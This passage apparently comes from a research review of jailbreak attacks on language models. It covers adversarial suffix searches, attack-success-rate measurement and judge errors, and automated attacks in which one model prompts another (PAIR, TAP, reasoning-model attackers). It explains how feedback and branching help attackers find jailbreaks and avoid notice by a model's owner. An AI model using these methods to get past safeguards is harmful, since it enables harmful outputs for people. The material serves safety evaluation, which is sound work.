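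The count offers little protection against jailbreaks. It applies only when the reply is longer than the prompt, and a user can usually write a long prompt. Nearly all the texts it excludes are strings of unrelated tokens that nobody wants. An attacker also rarely needs one exact text. A prohibited answer with 30 places where either of two words would work has about a billion wordings, any of which would do. In the Paris example, any reply that names the city counts as a success. Commercial models also usually draw tokens at random, so one prompt can produce many replies.

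### Prompts as programs

Some theorists have asked whether a prompt can make a fixed model compute any function, which would be more than producing any one output. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention unit can approximate any continuous function when the prompt consists of freely chosen vectors inserted into the model. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proved that there is a transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt.

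These results are about what some transformer can do, and may not apply to a commercial model. Petrov's thesis explains why. A prefix can take attention away from the rest of the input, but within an attention layer it reduces the attention to all the other tokens by the same factor. If a layer attends twice as much to one word of a question as to another, it will still do so after any prefix, unless the prefix has changed the vectors it receives from earlier layers. The universal models avoid this restriction because their weights are specially chosen. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed, for a given single layer, sets of input-output pairs that no prompt of any length could make it reproduce. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers have yet to explore how well prompting can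 approximate discrete functions, which operate on separate items such as tokens.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) went further and proved that even one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any sufficiently smooth function, though the prompt may need many vectors or large ones. A random layer contains no information about the function, so the prompt has to supply all of it. Such proofs therefore show how far an input can control a network, but they are not evidence that a safety-trained model contains the information an attacker wants.

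### Experiments on real tokens

The best evidence for real tokens comes from experiments. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tested whether adding up to ten tokens in front could make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what came next. Across three pretrained models, this worked more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that really followed in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens.

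For targets drawn at random from the whole vocabulary of one model, Falcon-7b, the rate was 46%. Some of the tokens the model had ranked least likely became its top prediction after four or fewer added tokens. Among the tokens reached, the original rank made almost no difference to how many added tokens were needed. A low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to how hard a token is to elicit.

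The searches may have missed some working prompts, so the true rates could be higher. But the targets were single tokens, and forcing one token achieves much less than forcing a complete harmful answer. It can still matter, because safety training has its largest effect on the first few tokens of a reply. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that, in a single attention layer, k added vectors of limited size can't correct the output if the existing text pulls it too far from the target. This limit loosens in proportion to k, so longer prompts can reach more outputs.

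Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much input it takes to dictate longer outputs, using strings of random tokens as targets. In a model with 70 million weights, a simple search needed about eight chosen input tokens to fix each output token. One freely chosen vector fixed about 24 output tokens in the same model and about 128 in a model with 1.4 billion weights. A vector holds far more information than a token, and after adjusting for this, Fort found that the two attacks were equally strong to within a factor of two. This suggests that typed text gives weak control mainly because it carries little information.

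Random strings are the hardest outputs to produce, because the model has no tendency to write them. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues described below, a search over 20 tokens made a larger chat model output an exact harmful sentence 88% of the time. These sentences averaged 16 tokens. The models and search methods differed, but the attacker probably also benefited from the model's tendency to write grammatical text.

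### How feedback narrows the search

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues measured how often automated searches missed prompts that were known to exist (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). They first tried very large numbers of prompts on GPT-2 to collect cases in which a prompt produced a token that normally appeared about once in a million times. They then ran the best search methods of the time to look for a working prompt in each case. The better method succeeded in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. An experimenter who relied on the search alone would have judged GPT-2 far more resistant than it was.

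Carlini and colleagues had more success with images than with text. They attacked four open models that accept images, and in every case found an image that made the model produce the harmful text they wanted. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker with the model's weights can adjust an image in small steps, much as Jiang and Haghtalab adjusted their input vectors. The gap between vectors and tokens therefore gives less protection to a model that accepts images. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would also succeed with text.

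A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It looked for a suffix of 20 tokens to add to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such suffixes. The search tested 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, which is about one in 10⁸⁵ of the possibilities. It still got Vicuna, an open chat model, to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests, and Llama 2 7B chat to attempt 56 of 100.

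A working prompt is much easier to find if the attacker can tell which changes help before any attempt succeeds. A thief facing a lock with 20 dials of 32,000 positions each would normally have to try whole combinations one by one, but if each dial clicked at the right position, he could set them one at a time in at most 640,000 tries. In the search by Zou and colleagues, the feedback was the probability that the model would begin its reply by agreeing to the request. This probability can rise from one in a billion to one in a million while the model still refuses every time, so the attacker can see progress long before the attack works.

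An attacker who has the model's weights can also calculate a gradient, which estimates how the score would change for every possible replacement of a single token. The method tested a sample of the most promising replacements, kept the best one and repeated the process. The tokens' effects depend on one another, so a replacement that helps now may get in the way later, but many combinations of tokens work.

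Zou and colleagues also showed that the task is much easier when the attacker accepts any wording in the response. An older method tested for comparison made Vicuna produce an exact harmful sentence in 25% of cases and attempt a harmful request in 95%. For Llama 2 the rates were 3% and 45%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the prompt contained only the searched tokens in the first task but also stated the request in the second.

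The suffixes worked on requests and models that the search had not used. Zou and colleagues found a single suffix using 25 requests, and it succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2. They also tried suffixes from open models on commercial ones, whose weights they did not have. When they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. An attacker could thus search on one model and use the result on another, but success varied widely between models. All these models date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current systems.

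An attacker without access to the model's weights or token probabilities gets much coarser feedback. Two refusals may look the same even if one prompt came far closer to succeeding. The attacker then needs another way to choose the next prompt, and a language model that can read the replies may help.

### When the search could be hard

Some prompts could exist but be practically impossible to find. Suppose a developer builds a model that names Paris only if the prompt contains a secret number. The model stores only a scrambled version of the number, made with a one-way function of the kind that protects passwords, and compares it with the scrambled form of whatever the user types. A working prompt exists, but reading the weights doesn't reveal it, and a number with one wrong digit scores no better than any other wrong number.

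Jiang and Haghtalab accept, in a remark rather than a theorem, that finding an input for a given output may be intractable in the worst case. They argue correctly that this would give no meaningful guarantee of safety. Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method solves every instance, but an attacker needs to solve only some and can choose which requests, wordings and models to try. Ordinary safety training also adjusts weights gradually to change probabilities, rather than building a lock like the one above, and the 2023 experiments show that these probabilities can rise as a prompt gets closer to working.

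Their further claim, that the spread of jailbreaks suggests that computation is rarely the obstacle in practice, is weaker, because people publish the jailbreaks they find and seldom report the searches that fail. The outside testers who found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 certainly lacked something they needed to find one, although they faced filters as well as safety training. Experiments are still needed to determine how hard the search is for a particular model.

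### Forcing a known answer and getting a new one

An attacker has to choose the target output before using the surjectivity theorem. Jiang and Haghtalab could make GPT-2 output a newspaper sentence because they already had the sentence. The simplest text version of this is asking a model to repeat a passage, and the attacker learns nothing from the result. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous substance can't specify the correct instructions as a target, so they can't use the theorem to obtain them.

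Known outputs can still be harmful. A company may not want its assistant to produce abuse, even if the user supplied the words. The problem is more serious for robots, where the output is a movement. Jiang and Haghtalab proved a version of their theorem for one common design of robot controller, in which almost any sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that would cause it. An attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit someone. The harm then comes from the action, and the attacker doesn't need to learn anything from the machine. (Here too the proof assumes free choice of the input vectors, which a camera may not allow.)

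An attacker can get new information by forcing a part of the reply that they know and letting the model supply the rest. Jiang and Haghtalab describe such a reply as a known opening followed by unknown content. The search by Zou and colleagues worked this way, since its score depended only on an agreeable opening. Their suffixes are also good evidence that the content came from the model, because a 20-token suffix could not have contained the answers to the 100 new requests, which the search had never used. The researchers counted any reasonable attempt as a success, so their results don't show whether those answers were correct.

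A model that begins a harmful reply doesn't always continue it. Carlini and colleagues found that the models they tested generally did, but in a few cases Vicuna produced the abusive phrase that the attack had targeted and then added that it was joking or that such language was inappropriate. Safety training can aim for this kind of recovery. If a model recovered reliably, an attacker would need a prompt that keeps the whole reply harmful, not just its opening.

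## What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence on how easy jailbreaks are to find is reported as an attack success rate (ASR). For example, Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of 84% for one suffix on new requests to Llama 2. The rate depends on the target model, the choice of requests, the number of attempts and the judge. Even for the same model, changing any of the other three can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

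### How attempts add up

Suppose researchers test n requests and allow the attacker up to K attempts at each one. The usual formula is

ASR = (1/n) × (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if the judge counts at least one reply to request i as a success, and 0 otherwise. The ASR is therefore a share of requests, not of replies. If an attacker gets ten attempts at each of 50 questions about France, and the target names Paris once for each of 20 questions, the ASR is 40%, although only 4% of the 500 replies contain the name.

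More attempts raise the ASR even if the attack itself gets no better. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400.

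The formula doesn't fit an adaptive attacker, which chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. It may learn from a refusal, so later attempts succeed more often than the first. But it may also keep refining an idea that can't work, in which case 90 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

Repeated attempts also don't count as separate attempts when the model decodes deterministically, because it gives the same reply each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes this fault in part of its own experiment, where the hundred attempts at each request differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processed them. The researchers reran the whole experiment with the target choosing its tokens at random, and they recommend routinely counting the distinct replies to each request.

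The ASR after many attempts also depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. If 100 requests each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, the ASR reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, but if one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, it stays at 1%. Real tests fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan attacked Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, with strong prompt injections and succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts with the same 4.7% chance would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so the simple formula is nearly right for ten attempts but much too high for 100.

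Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replaced the single p with a distribution of probabilities across requests. Under their model, when K is large, the share of requests that still resist after K attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−c), much more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. The exponent c is small if many requests have a success chance close to zero. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, and were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate as its true one, was wrong by 12.0 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe, so it tends to underestimate a persistent attacker's success rate.

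The same experiments show why a comparison of two attacks has to state the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often on a single attempt than suffixes from a model trained to write them. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

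### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges by having each score the same attack results. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, three small open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). Each attack tried the same 50 harmful requests on each model.

The simplest judge looks for a list of refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. Another is a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the written criteria of an existing test called StrongREJECT. It gives a refusal zero, and rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing (c). The published scoring rule combines the two ratings as

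score = (s + c − 2) / 8

A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so the two ratings have to add up to at least 7.

The table gives the average ASR over the three models for four of the attacks, and for the same requests with no attack.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the prompts) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
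| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack, one attempt | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into low-resource languages (those with little training text) ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 selected replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The simplest judge counted these replies as successes because they contained no refusal phrase, although the attacker learned nothing from them.

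The result for PAIR matters more for whether a language model can do the searching. The 21% suggests that a model usually fails to find jailbreaks for these models, while the 91% alone would suggest that it can find them for almost any request. Even 21% may be too high, because the judge, Qwen3-30B, also guided PAIR's search. The attack could have found replies that this judge was especially likely to count as successes.

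No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier labeled none of the fictional scenarios as successes, while Qwen3-30B labeled 37.3% of them as successes. The judges may have applied different definitions of success, or one may have made mistakes, and only independent human labels could settle which.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of attempts each attack got and kept the same judge, Qwen3-30B. On Vicuna, repeatedly rewriting the request had a success rate of 64%, and fictional scenarios had a rate of 32%. But rewriting had used five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the scenarios had received one reply per request. When rewriting was cut to one search and the scenarios were given five replies, so that each attack could collect at most five replies per request, the rates became 16% for rewriting and 66% for the scenarios. Rewriting now also had one starting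 point instead of five, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the reversal came from the number of replies alone.

In another experiment, they used no attack and sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, with the default amount of randomness. In the main test, with one attempt per request, all three judges had scored the unchanged requests at 0% on this model. After 100 attempts, the ASR was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put it at about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per attempt would be enough to produce an ASR of 50% after 100 attempts. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 50 requests would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

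Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful replies less likely but doesn't rule them out, which agrees with the probabilities described earlier. They leave this as a hypothesis because some of the replies counted as successful attacks were incoherent text containing words from the request.

We can infer very little about large current models from the rates themselves. Two of the three targets date from 2023, all are small, and nobody repeated the full experiment to see how much the results vary. With 50 requests, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction when generalized to similar requests. The gap between judges might also narrow on a larger model, which would be less likely to mistake a request in an unfamiliar language for a translation exercise. The arithmetic of repeated attempts and the need to check the judge should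 still apply to large current models. Success rates also grow with attempts on newer models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in a prompt-injection test Anthropic ran, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with 15.

### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

A judge that looks accurate on single replies can still be unreliable over many attempts, because one wrongly flagged reply is enough for a request to count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, would produce an ASR of 39.5% after 50 attempts per request, even if the target never produced anything harmful.

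Judges can also flag harmless replies or miss harmful ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were not harmful. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. A study that used the least sensitive of these judges could miss almost every jailbreak and make its target look safe.

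*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found false alarms on a larger scale. People checked 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack, some of which collected thousands of replies per request. When the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that were actually harmful, the attack that had ranked best in one comparison became the worst.

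Multiplying by 22% is a rough correction, and it can badly understate the attack's success when a judge flags several replies to one request. If the judge flags ten replies and each independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. For this reason, the researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

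*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested four other judges on a selection of replies, half of them harmful, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance. This makes them look worse than they are, because the selection contained only replies that one judge had already labelled harmful, rightly or wrongly. It therefore left out plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to classify. The result does show that automated judges have trouble with borderline replies, and an attack that searches through thousands of replies will find many of those.

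### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, even if both trials counted their patients carefully. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its quantity.

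A published comparison on Llama 2 13B chat reported attack success rates of 0.89 for a method that varied the model's settings and 0.31 for the gradient-based search by Zou and colleagues. The first method collected 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to select the most promising one. The second was allowed one reply at the end of its search. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show which method finds better attacks.

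Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words very randomly, and got an ASR of 0.83. In an earlier study with the same requests and a similar number of attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate by the researchers' own second condition. It is still a good reason to require that any new attack beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

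Their other main example concerns the judge. If the true success rate is a, the rate that a judge reports for single attempts will on average be

(share of real successes it catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

Suppose that two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5. On the first system's replies, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 0.46. On the second system's replies, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 0.60. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, and the systems are equally safe, yet the first appears much safer. Researchers therefore need the judge's error rates for each target, not just its overall accuracy. They also need them for each attack, because some attacks produce garbled replies that are unusually hard to judge.

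### What survived human checking

Human checking can also greatly change the result for large commercial models. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used a program to reword 97 unsafe requests from an existing test set, for example by swapping synonyms or paraphrasing. They sent the originals and 1,836 reworded versions to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models refused more than 95% of the originals.

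Three automated classifiers voted on each reply. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with a reworded one. Three researchers then checked whether each reworded request kept the harmful purpose of the original and whether the model had really complied. Both were true in only 19 cases, or 6.1%.

Most of the others failed because the rewording had changed the request. In 159 cases the harmful purpose was gone, and in 65 more the researchers found it unclear or could not agree. Something similar would happen in the Paris example if a program reworded a question about "the French capital" so that it seemed to ask about investment. The model would correctly answer, and a judge that saw only an answer would record a jailbreak. Of the cases where the purpose was preserved or unclear, the researchers judged that 94 replies did not genuinely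 comply.

Of the flagged cases, 28% kept the harmful purpose, compared with 89% in a separate sample of 150 reworded prompts. The flagged share is lower because a model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless. Any search that keeps the prompts a model answers will therefore tend to collect harmless ones, unless it checks that the prompts still have a harmful purpose.

Running the prompts again would not have exposed these errors, because a harmless rewording gets an answer every time. The researchers sent every flagged prompt four more times, and the classifiers again counted about 80% of the replies as compliant.

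The 6.1% is the share of automatic alarms that people confirmed, not the models' ASR. The confirmed cases came from 11 of the 167 pairs of model and request that the study could test, which gives an ASR of 6.6%. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers checked only the flagged replies and not any jailbreaks the classifiers missed. Agreement among the three researchers was also only moderate. Still, the 19 cases are good evidence that simple rewording sometimes gets past the safeguards of large 2026 models. The prompts were written without any feedback from the targets, so the study is weak evidence of how often a determined search would succeed.

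### Questions to ask of a published rate

Interpreting an ASR starts with knowing which requests the researchers used. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 requests in their repetition experiment and found some that no reasonable policy would forbid, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political activities category, they considered one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers harmless requests raises the ASR without doing anything wrong. Differences in ASR between categories are also hard to interpret, because the requests in one may be easier to refuse than those in another.

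The number of attempts in a test should match what the attacker of concern could make. Someone with a downloaded model can try as often as their computer allows, while a customer of a commercial service may lose their account after a few suspicious messages. A study is more useful if it reports the ASR at several numbers of attempts, along with the ASR from repeating the unchanged request the same number of times. Some researchers instead report the resources needed to find a jailbreak.

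The most important evidence about a judge is a comparison of its verdicts with human verdicts on replies from the same models and attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports its judges' error rates separately for each model and each kind of harm. It also matters whether the judge that produced the final rate had guided the attack, as Qwen3-30B did with PAIR.

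A product name alone may not identify the model. In the prompt-injection test that Schneier on Security describes, attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6 had success rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. The rate fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A published rate should therefore come with the exact version, the date of the test and the filters that were running.

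A reply can count as a success even if it is of no use to anyone. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when they would fail in practice. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, so a wrong answer that is detailed and confident can score well. This hardly matters for abuse or threats, because the text itself does the harm. But for requests about weapons or malware, the rate measures how often the model stopped refusing rather than how often it gave real help.

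## Experiments with one language model prompting another

In PAIR, one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compared, a language model writes the prompts. Researchers have built attacks of this kind since 2022, and the later ones run without human intervention. People still choose the requests, the judge and the attacker's instructions, and those instructions mattered a great deal in the later experiments.

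### How the loop works

The attacker A starts with a goal and an empty record, C. In each round it writes a prompt P, the target T returns a reply R, and the judge J gives a score S:

P ~ A(goal, C)

R ~ T(P)

S = J(P, R)

The sign ~ means that the text on its left is sampled from the model's probabilities. If the score counts as a success, the search ends. Otherwise P, R and S are added to the record, which the attacker reads before writing the next prompt.

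In the Paris example, the attacker might first ask for the capital of France. Suppose the target replies that it can't name the city but offers to describe it. The judge scores the attempt as a failure because the reply doesn't contain "Paris". A program that received only the score would learn almost nothing, but a language model can infer from the reply that descriptions are allowed and next ask for the full postal address of the Eiffel Tower.

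Unlike the gradient-based search by Zou and colleagues, a search run by a language model needs only the text of the target model's replies. The searching model already has a good idea of how people phrase requests, so even its first attempt is fluent and on topic, and it searches a far smaller set of prompts.

### Test questions written in bulk

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the earliest of these experiments. In a single sequence with no loop, one model wrote questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights from the AI company DeepMind. Gopher also wrote the questions. Its one-line instruction was to write questions to ask someone, with no mention of giving offence. Of the 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew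 an offensive reply.

The attacker never saw the replies, but the researchers fed the results back through training. They first trained the question-writer on the questions that had worked, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each offensive reply. The success rate rose above 40%. By then, however, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had found one kind of question that worked and kept asking it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point, the model wrote questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. (Researchers still train attackers by reinforcement learning, as Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues did in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026).)

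These results show that a language model can find many failures in another model. They provide little evidence about safety training, because the chatbot was a pretrained model with a hand-written introduction and had never been trained to refuse. Perez and colleagues also wrote that finding no harmful replies is evidence of low risk only for questions like the ones tested.

### PAIR

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used a language model to attack models with safety training, revising its prompts based on the results of earlier attempts. Their method is called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker, usually the open model Mixtral 8x7B, reads the full record of a search and writes a short assessment of its last attempt along with each new prompt. The target sees only the newest prompt.

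The experiment used 100 harmful requests on seven targets, with at most 90 prompts per request. The judge was Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision. The last also counts the prompts used in failed searches, assuming that each used all 90.

| Target | Success rate | Prompts per success | Prompts per success, counting failed searches |
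|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | none |

The "twenty queries" of the title are therefore the number used in a successful search. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which requests will work also spends queries on failed searches. On the two most resistant models that PAIR broke at all, including these failures multiplies the number of queries per success by 40 or more. Even so, PAIR needed few queries by the standards of its time. The gradient-based search used about 256,000 prompts per request and succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% to Llama 2. (It had done much better on Llama 2 in the test by Zou and colleagues, who used different requests and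 a different judge.) A successful PAIR search on Vicuna, the easiest target, took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

It's less clear how much of this success came from reading the replies. When Chao and colleagues let the searches run longer, most successes still came in the first or second round, and very long searches did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. They therefore divided the 90 prompts among many short searches. PAIR's success seems to come more from starting many searches than from refining the prompts within each one.

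The attack's success also depended partly on instructions the researchers wrote for the attacker. They wrote three sets, and one of them produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna. Removing the worked examples from the instructions lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%. Removing the written self-assessment lowered it only to 87%. That smaller drop may be chance, because what appears to be the same standard set-up scored 93% in this test and 88% in the main one.

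The targets could write only 150 tokens, about a hundred words, so a reply counted as a jailbreak was often just the start of an answer. When the researchers compared Llama Guard with three human annotators, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies, so the success rates could be too high or too low.

Some of the prompts also worked on models that the search had never queried. Of the prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4, 71% worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro. At most 2% worked on Llama 2 or either version of Claude, the models that had also resisted PAIR's direct attacks. Chao and colleagues think that readable prompts transfer well because they exploit weaknesses common to models trained on similar data.

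### Branching and pruning

PAIR revises each prompt in a single chain, so one bad revision can waste the rest of that search. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which the attacker writes several versions of each prompt. An evaluator model discards versions that look unlikely to work before the target sees them. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and only the best prompts go on to the next round.

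*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes TAP as a beam search, a standard way of exploring a tree without following every branch. To illustrate with invented numbers, writing three new versions of each of five surviving prompts gives 15 candidates. If the evaluator discards six, the target answers the other nine, and the five with the highest scores survive. The search ends when a prompt scores 10 out of 10.

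The first pruning step removes prompts that no longer ask for what the attacker wanted. Such harmless rewordings caused many of the false alarms in the study by Moshood and colleagues.

Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 prompts to the target, compared with 60% and 37.7 prompts for the best earlier method. Against GPT-4o, the success rates were 94% and 78%, and TAP used 60% fewer prompts. In many such comparisons, a higher success rate could come from extra attempts on the target, but TAP made fewer. PAIR and TAP succeeded less often when researchers added existing defences to the targets, but still worked on some requests.

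The researchers also removed each feature in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning it stayed within 12 percentage points, but the attack needed almost twice as many prompts. Branching therefore finds the jailbreaks, while pruning shifts work from the target to the evaluator. That is a good trade for an attacker whose account the company may be watching, because calls to the evaluator don't pass through the target's owner. (The published counts leave those calls out, so they understate the total computation.)

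### How PAIR fares on later models

All the targets described so far date from 2024 or earlier. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR on much newer models as one of 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model behaved as it should, so 96 means that PAIR succeeded about 4% of the time.

The labels in their tables are also imprecise. "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These are the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and the researchers last tested them in late 2025. The table below uses the full names and shows the PAIR score beside two others from the same study. One is for ready-made jailbreaks, which don't adapt to the target, and the other is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

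| Model | Resisted PAIR | Resisted ready-made jailbreaks | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99 | 99.7 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | 99.5 | 80.7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 88 | 99.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 98.8 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 20 | 94.9 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 84.2 | 92.6 |

PAIR separates these models far better than the ready-made jailbreaks do. Gemini 3 Flash looks nearly as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 against those jailbreaks (second column), but PAIR, a method from 2023, jailbroke it about 80% of the time. Developers can train a model against jailbreaks already in circulation, but PAIR writes new ones for each target.

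GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted PAIR well but also refused about 85% of the harmless requests (last column). Across all the models in the study, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39). Haiku 4.5 also resisted PAIR well, but it refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-oss 120B.

Deniz and colleagues do not state which model acted as PAIR's attacker or how many attempts it had, so it would be unwise to compare these scores with the earlier rates. For example, the best earlier method succeeded against GPT-4o 78% of the time in the tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, while PAIR succeeded about 95% of the time in the tests by Deniz and colleagues. Deniz and colleagues also left the providers' content filters on, so a score for a commercial model reflects the company's whole service, while a score for an open model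 run on the researchers' own computers mostly reflects the model's training.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP both run the attacker inside a procedure that decides when to start again, what to keep and what to discard. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, removed nearly all of that procedure. They gave instructions to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let it talk to the target. They first released the study in August 2025. The February 2026 version in *Nature Communications* has the same main figures and adds further checks.

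The attackers were four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests with Grok 3, in seven categories such as cybercrime and weapons, and checked the requests by hand.

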